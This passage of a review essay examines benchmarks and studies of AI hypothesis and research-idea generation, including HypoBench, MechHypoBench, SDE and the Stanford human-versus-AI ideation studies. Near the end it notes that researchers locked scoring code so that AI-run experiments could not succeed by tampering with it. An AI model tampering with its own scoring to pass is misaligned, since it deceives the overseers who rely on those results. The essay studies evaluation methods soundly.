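Yang and colleagues accept that proposals built on other inspirations may also be good. One reply is that a match is still informative, because a detailed proposal that agrees with a paper in a leading journal is unlikely to be a lucky guess. The match rate therefore gives a rough minimum for how often a model has a worthwhile idea. The method can also compare models if it misses about the same number of good alternatives from each. But I expect it to miss more from the most original models, which a test of hypothesis generation should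 be able to identify.

Another reply is to change what counts as correct. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a system that proposes hypotheses from AI papers, and counts a hypothesis as a hit when any later paper takes the same core approach to the same problem. This gives credit for more than one idea per question but favours ideas that many people are about to have.

*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced TruthHypo, a benchmark that avoids the problem by allowing only a few answers. Each of its 2,024 questions names two items, such as a chemical and a gene, and asks whether the relation between them is positive, negative or absent. The positive and negative answers come from a database of relations extracted from biomedical papers. Xiong and colleagues used relations that several papers reported from 2024 onwards and removed any pair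 that papers from before 2023 had linked.

GPT-4o answered 62% correctly from memory and 67% when it also received older papers and database entries. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 43% to 40% with the same help. Always giving the most common answer for each type of pair would score 41%. The answers are easy to mark, but whoever chose the pair has already done much of the work of forming a hypothesis. The objection also still partly applies, because "no relation" means that the database contains no link, so a model that correctly predicted an undiscovered link would be marked wrong.

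Xiong and colleagues also built a check for ungrounded claims, called KnowHD. It splits a model's reasoning into individual claims and calculates what share of them the older papers and database support. On questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o mini was right 61% of the time overall and 73% of the time when KnowHD found support for more than 80% of its claims. The check was less helpful with free-form hypotheses. Two experts compared 54 pairs of hypotheses with very different scores and judged the better-supported one more likely to be true 59% of the time. A new step in an argument will often lack support in older papers, so the check may mark down original ideas as well as errors.

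**HypoArena**, from *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tests models without matching their proposals to a published answer. It has 988 cases from biomedicine, machine learning, social science, finance, computer failures and accident investigations. The model receives observations, anomalies and incomplete records, with no research question, and must propose what to investigate. To create the cases, one AI agent rewrites finished reports without their conclusions, and a second checks whether the text still reveals the answer. Human experts examined 60 cases and found that 92% met every criterion.

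An LLM judge compares two models' proposals on qualities such as insight and use of the evidence, and a statistical model turns the results into ratings. The judge also compares the models' proposals with the hypothesis from the original report, which is unlabelled. The original hypotheses ranked fourth of 16, with a rating of 1,591, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1,654), Claude Opus 4.6 (1,653) and GPT-5.4 (1,631). They ranked second in accident investigations, their best field, and ninth in social science, their worst.

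The three models' hypotheses were not necessarily more likely to be true, because the judge assessed how good they looked given the evidence, and nobody tested them. Zhong and colleagues asked experts to judge 1,500 comparisons, and the experts' overall ranking of the models was almost the same as the judge's, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On a stricter measure, agreement was 0.90 overall but only 0.53 in biomedicine. Bao and colleagues found that model judges agreed poorly with scientists about individual hypotheses. Such judges could still rank models well, because errors on individual hypotheses can average out.

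### How much the background gives away

The person or model that prepares the background has already seen the answer and can easily include part of it by accident. The survey for the terahertz paper names two mechanisms of absorption, guided mode resonance and localised surface plasmon resonance, and the paper's hypothesis attributes the film's absorption to the same two. A model that saw the survey would have had a large hint. Even a plain list of references contains hints, since authors choose many references because of the idea they are about to propose.

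*ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) measures the effect of extra information by revealing it in stages. Models predict, in one sentence, the main finding of each of 45 papers published in March 2026. At first the model sees only the topic and a research question of fewer than ten words. It then also gets the null hypothesis, which says that the treatment makes no difference, and finally the experimental procedure. GPT-5 breaks the prediction and the real finding into separate claims and compares them. The resulting F1 score combines the share of real claims that the tested model predicted with the share of its predicted claims that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

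| Model | Question only | With null hypothesis | With procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Most of the improvement comes from the null hypothesis, which contains the variables that matter. The procedure adds almost nothing. This suggests that including the variables in a test, as TruthHypo does, removes a substantial part of the difficulty.

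The high scores with only a question are less impressive than they look. One study compared a new potash treatment for plant fibres in plastic with the usual sodium hydroxide treatment, and found that potash made the material significantly stiffer and more stable when heated. With the full procedure, GPT-5.4 predicted that potash would be comparable or slightly better, and it scored 1.0 because the marking is based mostly on the direction of an effect, not its size. Papers also tend to report that a new treatment works, so a model can do well by guessing that it will.

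The choice of papers is another weakness. Lew and colleagues found them by keyword search, and several are reviews with no experiment to predict. The search for "mechanical materials" returned a study of patients on mechanical ventilation.

### Whether the model has already read the paper

To limit contamination, Liu and colleagues used only papers from 2024 or later, and they repeated the tests on those published after July 2024, when Claude 3.5 Haiku's training data end. Haiku's retrieval score fell only from 44.3% to 43.7%, and its composition score from 42.6% to 41.1%, so memory probably contributed little. The comparison is less informative for GPT-4o, which could not have trained on either group because its data end in October 2023.

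A date limit protects a test only until developers release newer models. *ShadowMiner v1* rejected a public benchmark for this reason. The benchmark's papers came out after GPT-4o's cut-off, but the system used GLM-4.7, which was released more than two years after that cut-off and might have trained on them. ResearchBench's 2024 papers now carry the same risk. Liu and colleagues can extract newer papers automatically, but then scores from different years come from different tests.

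Developers do not always publish their models' cut-off dates, so Chen and colleagues estimated some of them from release dates. They also looked for the date each paper first became public in any form, because a preprint can appear months before the journal version. All seven models did worse, by an average of 2.7 percentage points, on papers that appeared after 22 March 2026, the latest estimated cut-off. The models may have memorised some of the earlier papers, but differences between the two groups of papers could also explain the drop. They still found some of the ideas in the later papers, which they could not have memorised if the estimated dates are right.

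*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set deals with only one. Leaks during a run, for example through a web search, are especially awkward because nobody can rule them out when a benchmark is released. Lew and colleagues kept their models offline, which prevented a search for the paper but also took away a tool that scientists would normally let the models use. An examiner who invents the data can let models search the web, because there is no paper to find.

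## Hypotheses tested against hidden rules and simulations: HypoBench, MechHypoBench and SDE

An examiner who invents the data knows exactly which rule produced them, but real observations do not come with that knowledge. If green lakes tend to have phosphorus-rich mud, the records alone cannot show what would happen to a lake if the phosphorus were removed. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason for building its benchmark, OpenHypBench, which plants causal rules in public data tables. One kind of rule produces Simpson's reversal, in which a trend across the whole table runs the opposite way within each group. Because the examiner knows the rule, a model that picks the right variables can still lose marks for getting the direction, size or conditions of the effect wrong.

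Simulated data are much tidier than real data. A simulated lake has only the causes its programmer thought of, while studies of real lakes have to deal with unmeasured causes, faulty instruments and records that end when funding runs out. Scoring can also be inexact, even though the hidden rule is known. A model may find a true pattern in the table that the examiner did not plant, and somebody still has to decide whether two differently worded sentences describe the same rule.

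HypoBench plants simple rules in short texts and lists. MechHypoBench takes its rules from scientific papers and applies them to real measurements. SDE has no planted rule in most of its projects and scores the model's proposals with a simulator or a set of past results.

### HypoBench

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines hypothesis generation as explaining an observation, as distinct from proposing research ideas. The benchmark has 194 data sets on 12 subjects. Seven subjects use real data, such as pairs of tweets labelled by which one people shared more, or hotel reviews labelled as genuine or fake. A model reads labelled examples and writes hypotheses, such as "tweets that address the reader directly get more retweets". Nobody knows the true rule for these seven subjects, so the benchmark tests whether a model can use the hypotheses to label new examples correctly.

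By that measure the hypotheses helped. On examples from new sources, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 labelled 60% correctly with no help and 78% with hypotheses it had written from data and published research. A small Llama model that Liu and colleagues trained directly on examples did about as well, at 77%. On new examples from the original sources, however, the trained model reached 85%, while Qwen with its hypotheses reached only 76%. The real data seem to contain patterns that the hypotheses missed, though some may be quirks of one source that a good hypothesis should ignore.

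The other five subjects have known rules, and in most of them a program applies the rule to invented people. It might admit students to college according to their grades and publications, or assign voters to parties according to their opinions. In the election task, the model reads invented tweets and has to work out that tax policy or gun rights might matter. This partly solves the problem of tables that already have a column for every cause, but only partly because the college task still lists each student's grades, publications and letters.

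Liu and colleagues make the rules harder to find in several ways. They increase the number of features that matter, combine conditions in decision trees up to four levels deep, flip up to 30% of the outcomes and add up to ten irrelevant features. They then calculate a hypothesis discovery rate:

discovery rate = share of true features found × correctness of the relationships proposed for them

GPT-4o judges both parts and rates each relationship from 0 to 1.

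Suppose a program creates 80 lakes and makes a lake green if its mud is rich in phosphorus and its deep water is low in oxygen. It then flips the outcome for one lake in ten.

| Mud | Deep water | Green lakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rich in phosphorus | Little oxygen | 18 of 20 |
| Rich in phosphorus | Plenty of oxygen | 2 of 20 |
| Poor in phosphorus | Little oxygen | 2 of 20 |
| Poor in phosphorus | Plenty of oxygen | 2 of 20 |

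A model that looks at one column at a time will find that 20 of the 40 lakes with phosphorus-rich mud are green, compared with 4 of the other 40. It might propose that phosphorus-rich mud turns lakes green. This hypothesis includes one of the two features, which scores 0.5, and its relationship contains one of the two conditions, which also scores 0.5 under the judge's instructions. The discovery rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

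If the model adds a separate claim that low oxygen turns lakes green, it has found both features. Each relationship is still half right, so the rate rises to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, even though the model never states that the two causes only work together. The rate does not count false hypotheses, so the model could also blame farms, fish and passing boats without lowering it.

The published results resemble the second answer. Averaged over all settings, the best model, GPT-4o mini, found 95% of the features but scored only 0.48 on relationships, for a discovery rate of 46%. OpenAI's o3 took a slightly different test, in which it saw all the training data at once and had to write exactly 20 hypotheses. It scored 0.99 on features and 0.52 on relationships. The relationship score is more informative, because finding the features is not very impressive when the data list them and the model has 20 guesses.

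Combinations of conditions caused much of the difficulty. A DeepSeek model had a discovery rate of 93.8% with one feature and no noise, but the best rate on the deeper trees was 38.8%. On the college task, o3 scored 1.00 with trees two levels deep, 0.45 with three and 0.25 with four.

The judge, GPT-4o, is less reliable on relationships than on features. Liu and colleagues had two people mark 100 pairs of hypotheses. On features, GPT-4o agreed with them 89% of the time, close to the 92% agreement between the two people. On relationships, which were scored on a five-point scale, GPT-4o came within one point of them 78% of the time, compared with 97% between the two people.

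Prior knowledge also affects results when the data are invented. When models guessed the rules for college admission without seeing any data, they scored above 50% at the easiest level. A model can easily guess that students with an A in maths get in, so Liu and colleagues made versions in which students with an F get in. Most of the models still found the simplest reversed rules, but on the more complex ones the average rate fell below 15%. Similarly, in the biology tests with reversed evidence, agents often kept to the textbook answer.

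A benchmark's known answer can also be poor science. In the marine task, which Liu and colleagues adapted from an earlier benchmark, the hypothesis counted as correct is that places with clearer water get more hours of sunlight, particularly when there are fewer clouds. Water clarity and sunlight may well be correlated, but clearer water does not cause more sunlight. A model that proposed a more sensible explanation could lose marks.

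### MechHypoBench

A rule that predicts which students are admitted may not explain why. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechHypoBench, a benchmark for testing mechanistic hypotheses, which are explanations of how a phenomenon comes about. It was released in October 2026 and has 300 tasks based on 244 papers from 14 fields.

To make a task, they take a mechanism from a paper and write it as equations. They then choose an unrelated set of real measurements and use the equations to calculate an outcome for each set of conditions recorded in it. The outcomes are invented, but the conditions, groupings and extra columns are real, so the data keeps some of the realism that a fully synthetic table loses, including gaps and clusters.

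Each set of conditions has four parts: the factor under study, its context, what happened earlier and the stage of the process. In a chemistry task, these could be the concentration of an ingredient, the state of the catalyst's surface, the catalyst's earlier treatment and how far the reaction has gone. Xie and colleagues replace most of the specialist names with neutral ones to stop agents from recalling the paper. This also prevents agents from using a chemist's background knowledge, so the task mainly tests reasoning from data.

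An agent can describe the mechanism in its own words. Comparing that wording with the original would be unreliable, so Xie and colleagues test what the hypothesis predicts. They hold back some of the data and choose pairs of conditions that differ in only one part. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Terra, is given the hypothesis but not the data, and estimates the probability that the outcome will rise, fall or stay the same. The main score is how often the direction it rates most likely is correct.

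The lake example shows why this works better than matching words. In one pair of lakes, both have phosphorus-rich mud and differ only in oxygen. In a second pair, both have phosphorus-poor mud and again differ only in oxygen. If the mud is the source, lower oxygen means more algae in the first pair but makes no difference in the second. An agent that blamed low oxygen alone would predict more algae in both pairs, and it would be wrong about the second even if its explanation were persuasive.

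A second measure penalises confident mistakes. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct direction. The penalty is 1.10 for giving all three directions an equal chance and 3.00 for giving the correct one only a 5% chance.

| Source of the hypothesis | Correct, easy tasks | Correct, hard tasks | Penalty, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism with its equations | 96.8% | 97.5% | 0.13 |
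| Mechanism described in words | 87.6% | 82.9% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 64.6% | 49.3% | 1.39 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 43.8% | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code | 49.2% | 34.0% | 2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 43.7% | 28.8% | 1.88 |
| A mismatched mechanism | 38.1% | 39.9% | 3.15 |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% | 2.00 |

Codex and Claude Code are general-purpose agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, while AI-Scientist-v2 was built for research. The description in words is the fairest standard for the agents. Even a correct description leaves some directions unclear, so a perfect answer would probably score between 80% and 90%.

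The mismatched mechanism did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on the hard tasks, probably because it committed to definite directions and was sometimes right by luck. Its large penalty shows that it was often confidently wrong. Every agent had a penalty above 1.10 on the hard tasks, so assigning equal probability to all three directions would have resulted in a lower penalty.

Some of the low scores come from agents that did not finish. General agents had 30 minutes per task and produced a valid answer in 214 to 289 of the 300 runs, depending on the agent and its settings. Xie and colleagues scored the missing answers as if the agent had offered no hypothesis. An agent that finished 214 tasks and scored 30% overall would have averaged about 35% on those tasks, so unfinished runs explain only part of the gap.

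Xie and colleagues classed a task as hard if a simple method that looked at each factor separately got at least six of ten comparisons wrong, so an agent that reported only the obvious trends would do badly by design. The agents do seem to have missed evidence in data they already had. When Xie and colleagues gave two of them summaries of how outcomes varied with conditions, drawn only from that data, both improved by 10 percentage points on a set of 40 tasks. Telling the agents to keep careful notes of their own findings added only about two points, and such notes would leave out any pattern the agent had never looked for.

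Systems designed for science did no better than Codex, a general agent. AI-Scientist-v2 used the same model as Codex and scored about five points lower. AutoDiscovery, which searches for surprising results and averaged 112 model calls per task, got about 27% right on 40 tasks, while Codex got 47% of the easy ones and 36% of the hard ones. Giving the general agents a library of instructions for scientific analysis made some of them faster but did not consistently improve their hypotheses.

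These results are recent, but Xie and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's strongest models. The interpreter is also closely related to GPT-5.6 Sol, which may make that model's writing easier for it to interpret.

### SDE's questions

In HypoBench and MechHypoBench, the agent gets its data once and then answers. Scientists usually propose a hypothesis, test it and try again. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, introduced the Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), which tests models on that cycle as well as on ordinary questions.

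To build SDE, specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics broke real research projects into recurring tasks, called scenarios. One is retrosynthesis, working backwards from a molecule to simpler ingredients. Another is working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, a set of peaks that depend on how its atoms are connected. The benchmark has 1,125 questions across 43 scenarios. Experts wrote some of the questions, and others were generated from databases.

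The best scores were 0.75 in materials science, 0.71 in biology and 0.60 in both chemistry and physics. GPT-5 scored highest in materials science and physics, and two Claude models led in biology and chemistry. On the hardest part of GPQA, the older multiple-choice test, GPT-5 scored 0.86. Song and colleagues take the gap as evidence that doing well in general science quizzes does not prepare a model for research.

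The differences between scenarios were much larger. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis and 0.23 on NMR structures, so a chemist could learn little from its average chemistry score about which tasks to give it. The question format accounts for some of the difference. The retrosynthesis questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. For an NMR question, GPT-5 might be given a list of peaks and a formula with 13 carbon atoms and one selenium atom, and it had to write out the entire structure as a string of symbols. Its score depended on how closely that structure resembled the correct molecule.

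Some of the questions also depend more on calculation than on scientific reasoning, because they ask for quantities that chemists normally get from software. Song and colleagues acknowledge that experts could hardly answer some of them without tools. An agent that can run code would find many of them much easier.

Letting models reason before answering improved their scores, but additional reasoning helped less. When asked whether a molecule meets Lipinski's rule of five, a set of limits that helps predict whether a drug will work as a pill, DeepSeek scored 0.65 without reasoning first and 1.00 with it. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high changed its score from 0.70 to 0.69 in biology, 0.74 to 0.75 in materials and 0.58 to 0.60 in physics. Chemistry improved more, from 0.53 to 0.60.

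### Errors that models share

Models from different companies tended to fail in the same scenarios. Song and colleagues compared GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores across scenarios was above 0.8. The researchers suggest that the models learned from similar data, and warn that a majority vote among them may not help much with the hardest questions.

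The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because some scenarios are probably harder for any model. Identical wrong answers are stronger evidence. All four models chose the same wrong answer on four of 22 questions about making metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals. But the expert who wrote the questions based some of the wrong options on common misconceptions, and these options may have misled all four models.

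A faulty answer key would produce the same pattern, since good models would agree with one another and disagree with the key. SDE has at least one questionable source of answers. In 140 questions about whether a chemical is flammable or toxic to inhale, a chemical counts as safe if its database record lacks the relevant hazard code, but the code could also be missing because nobody tested the chemical.

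Song and colleagues collected the two questions from each scenario that the leading models most often got wrong. Low scores on these 86 questions are unsurprising because they were chosen for the models' failures. GPT-5 Pro, which cost about 12 times as much to run as GPT-5, correctly answered nine that all the others missed, so a model of that generation could answer at least those nine.

### SDE's projects

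Song and colleagues also ran eight projects in which a model proposes candidates, a program scores them, and the model uses the scores to propose better ones. The program is usually a simulator, though in the genetics project it looks up results from past experiments.

In one project, the model looks for the palladium compound with the highest polarisability, which is how easily an electric field can shift a compound's electrons. There are 1.37 million possible compounds, each made by attaching molecules called ligands to a palladium atom. The model starts with a list of 50 ligands and the properties of 20 random compounds. It proposes ten more, software calculates their properties, and the model is given all the results so far before it proposes another ten.

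GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the best compound within about 100 proposals in all five runs. Choosing 100 compounds at random would give about a 1 in 14,000 chance of finding it. GPT-5's chat version, which does not reason before answering, failed in all five runs.

No model had done well on the benchmark's questions about metal compounds. Song and colleagues conclude that a model can make discoveries without detailed knowledge of how structure determines properties, if it can recognize promising directions. They also mention serendipity, but luck seems an unlikely explanation for a result that occurred in all 15 runs.

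A simpler explanation is that in the project, software does the calculations and the model only has to choose what to try next. Large atoms with loosely held electrons are easy to polarise, and a model that knows this rule of thumb would have a good start. The questions, by contrast, require exact properties, such as the voltage at which a compound gains an electron, with no software to calculate them. The low question scores are also weak evidence, because the two scenarios about properties of metal compounds contain only 18 questions in total.

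Retrosynthesis showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5 did well on the questions but planned complete routes to only 53 of 100 difficult molecules, compared with 60 for the older GPT-4o and 83 for the best conventional program. To plan a route, a model must write several valid steps in a row and keep track of the remaining molecules, rather than recognise a sensible step among multiple-choice options. Only 29% of GPT-5's steps were valid, compared with 37% of GPT-4o's. More than half of each model's steps failed the validity check because they used a reaction that was not in the project's database. Many of these were probably mistakes, but a workable new reaction would also have failed.

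The other projects also had mixed results. In a search for crystals, 55% of the structures GPT-5 produced were new, distinct and apparently stable, compared with 3% for an earlier specialised program. Another AI model estimated the stability, and nobody made the crystals. In a physics puzzle about arranging magnetic spins to minimise their energy, only DeepSeek-R1 beat a standard search algorithm.

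In the project closest to recovering a hidden mechanism, models look for equations that describe moving systems, such as oscillators. DeepSeek-R1 found equations accurate to within 10% for 59% of the systems, compared with 14% for PySR, a widely used program for this task. Under conditions outside the range of the data, its equations were that accurate for 52% of the systems. Some of its errors there were very large, however, and its average squared error was about 1,000 times that of always guessing the mean. An equation can fit the available data very well without being the law that produced them, which is why MechHypoBench tests hypotheses on unseen combinations of conditions.

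The newest models in SDE date from 2025, and several generations have followed, so its scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. The contrast between questions and projects should last longer, because it comes from what each task requires. In the palladium project, a model could make 100 guesses because each one took only a calculation, while the lake scientist gets one result each summer.

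## Blind review of research ideas, then trying them out: the Stanford studies

Most research ideas can't be scored by a simulator or checked against a published answer, so they are usually judged by experts. In an unusually large study of this kind, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) of Stanford University recruited 104 specialists in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Of these, 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them (24 did both). The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'. The team then had other researchers carry out some of the ideas, and the model's lead disappeared.

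All the ideas were about prompting, which means getting better answers from a language model by changing its instructions, without retraining it. Si and colleagues chose this subject because a researcher can test such an idea in a few months without expensive hardware. Each idea contains the hypothesis that the proposed method will work better than existing ones.

### How the 2024 study compared people with a model

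Each human writer picked one of seven topics, such as social bias or mathematics, and an AI agent produced an idea on the same topic, so that reviewers' preferences for certain topics would not favor either side. Both filled in the same template, which ran from a problem statement to a step-by-step experiment plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style, and Si checked that the human ideas had lost none of their content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and AI proposals apart were right half the time, no better than chance. The agent's proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words to the humans' 902, and some reviewers may have taken the extra detail for thoroughness.

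The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic it searched for related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then ranked them in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Reviewers saw three sets of 49 proposals: the human ideas, the agent's top-ranked ideas, and ideas that Si had picked by hand from the agent's output. The two AI sets shared 17 ideas.

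| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the agent | AI ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the team counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. For the agent's own top-ranked ideas, the lead in excitement was not significant when the team counted each idea as one data point. The differences in feasibility were small enough to be due to chance.

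Reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed 56% of the time. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66% of the time at one major AI conference and 72% at another. Individual errors largely cancel out over 49 ideas, so this disagreement doesn't overturn the novelty result, but the score of any single idea is unreliable. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

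A common objection is that the experts did not submit their best work. Of the 49 experts, 37 thought of their idea after joining the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The agent's entries were chosen as the best of about 200. The study therefore compared experts' ordinary ideas with a model's selected ones. Si and colleagues accepted the point and registered a plan to compare the agent's ideas with papers accepted at a later conference. They also said they would have people test the ideas, in response to the objection that ratings of untested ideas are subjective.

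### Carrying out the ideas

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same three researchers gave 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas to 43 new participants. Each participant named preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without learning where it came from. Participants had three months to carry out the idea and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They submitted their code and a four-page paper, which 58 experts reviewed blind.

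| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

The extra drop in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished below the human ones on every measure, but these differences are not significant when each project counts once. When each of the 181 reviews counts separately, they become significant for every measure except novelty. Counting each project once is the better test, because reviews of the same project are not independent. The data are therefore convincing evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but much weaker evidence that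 they were worse than the human ones. Neither group scored well, since the review form described an overall score of 4 as a rejection at a major conference.

### Why the ranking changed

One possible cause is that the participants altered the AI ideas. The AI proposal "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" included a plan to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and one of its reviewers thought this could be a major contribution. The participant who carried it out used an LLM judge instead, to save time and money. A reviewer of the finished paper complained that it was hard to know whether the answers had improved without human ratings.

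Six AI ideas, but no human ideas, had a planned human evaluation dropped in this way, because the human writers had planned more affordable experiments. But when the team left those six out, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by 1.92 points instead of 1.88. Participants made about three changes per project in both groups, and reviewers judged both groups about equally faithful to the original plans. Changes to the plans therefore explain very little of the fall.

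The information available to reviewers explains more. At the proposal stage, many of them assumed that the method would work and asked how good the paper would be if it did. Once the ideas had been tried, they could judge the results. One reviewer gave the AI idea "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low score because it did not clearly outperform a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs, which they had mostly overlooked in the proposals.

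One human idea that produced a good result in the study was to use several copies of a language model to hide dangerous knowledge. One copy would spot risky questions, others would answer or deflect them, and another would check the answers. In the participant's tests, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 71% to 26%, about what guessing would give, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 61% to 58%. Even this project's overall score averaged 5.3, just below the threshold for acceptance.

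*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) follows the two studies' argument step by step and also attributes the problem to the ideas and how people judged them, not to the changes participants made.

### What a proposal's score predicts

Within each group, proposal scores barely predicted how well the finished projects would score. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement scores among AI ideas it was −0.32, so proposals that reviewers rated more exciting tended to be rated less exciting after execution.

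If scores are about equally spread out before and after, a correlation of r gives this prediction:

expected score after = average after + r × (score before − average before)

For the effectiveness of AI ideas, r was 0.17. A proposal that scored 8, two points above the average, would be expected to score about 4.47 as a finished project (4.13 + 0.17 × 2), a third of a point above the average project. With so few projects, though, the true correlation could be moderately positive. Disagreement among reviewers also pushes the measured correlation towards zero, even if good proposals tend to become good projects.

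Some of the fall may be regression to the mean. Suppose scientists score 50 proposals and a funder keeps the best ten. Some of the ten will have had generous reviewers, so their average will probably drop when new people score them, even if none of the research has been done. The Stanford team did not select ideas for high scores, but by chance the AI ideas that participants carried out had scored better than AI ideas in general, while the human ideas they carried out had scored slightly worse than human ideas in general on most measures.

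The published averages suggest that regression to the mean could explain at most roughly half of the AI ideas' extra fall on some measures, and very little of it on novelty. On expected effectiveness, the 24 AI ideas had averaged 6.00, compared with 5.48 for all 49 of the agent's top-ranked ideas. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49. If the differences between ideas within each group were pure noise, new reviewers reading the same proposals would be expected to score each group at its average for all 49. The AI ideas would then fall by 0.52 and the human ideas would rise by 0.27, an extra fall of 0.79 for the AI ideas, compared with the actual 1.83. The same calculation accounts for 0.11 of the 1.04 points on novelty, 0.63 of the 1.84 on excitement and 0.65 of the 1.35 overall.

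The rest needs an error that reviewers share, because random errors shrink when one averages over 24 ideas and a common bias does not. Reviewers as a group may have been too impressed by unfamiliar combinations of techniques or by ambitious plans. The arithmetic also shows how much the study can claim:

extra fall for AI ideas = their lead before execution + their deficit after it

On effectiveness, the AI ideas' scores fell 1.83 points more than the human ideas' scores, which is the AI ideas' initial lead of 1.17 plus their final deficit of 0.66. If the two kinds of idea were equally good and the initial lead was an illusion, the extra fall would still have been 1.17 points. Only the other 0.66 suggests that the AI ideas were worse, and chance could explain it. I think the study is stronger evidence about reviewers than about models.

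Claude 3.5 Sonnet is many generations old, so the scores its ideas received are weak evidence about what current models would propose. The reviewers' difficulty in predicting results is still relevant, and proposals from better models might be even harder to judge if they are more persuasive.

The researchers warn that prompting ideas may not represent work that needs large data collections or long training runs, and that 43 projects is a modest number. They expect the method to work in other fields, though the conclusions may not hold there. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-generated research with human work and found the AI work 2.23 standard deviations behind on the quality of its ideas and 0.90 behind on their execution. The survey by Bao and colleagues covers more fields, but its ratings alone cannot show how the ideas would turn out if someone tried them.

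### Letting models run the experiments

Few people will repeat the Stanford experiment, because it took 103 hours per idea. Much of the later work on generating ideas still scores only the proposals. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) was motivated by the drop in scores after execution, but it relies on proxy ratings and does not claim that its proposals would lead to better finished research.

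Having models screen proposals is cheap but unreliable. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that 12 leading models passed 74% of the machine-learning proposals that human reviewers considered unsound. A harsher prompt cut this to 20%, but the models then passed only 36% of the sound ones. In *HindSight* (2026), ideas that an LLM judge rated more novel were less likely to match papers published later.

Models can also carry out the ideas. When Si and colleagues tried this in 2024, their agent wrote code that ran but often skipped or changed steps, which made the results misleading. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that worked much better. It turns ideas into code, runs hundreds of experiments in parallel and reports the scores. The two tasks were to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible and to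 improve an existing model's accuracy at mathematics. The researchers locked the scoring code so that no idea could succeed by tampering with it.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for its own ideas on the mathematics task, 84% of them ran, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. This supports an objection in *IdeaScientist* (2026) that scoring ideas by execution mixes the quality of an idea with the skill of whoever implements it. The Stanford study reduced that problem by randomly assigning the people who implemented the ideas.

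The team then let each model see its earlier results and propose new ideas over about ten rounds.

| Task | Starting program | Best result from a model | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results came from students in a Stanford course and from a public speed contest. The model's lead over the best student is too small to mean much, particularly because 69.4% was the highest of 500 scores on the same questions and probably includes some luck. The winning approach was also fairly plain. Sonnet found that a simpler training rule worked better here than the standard one, and then tuned its numerical settings.

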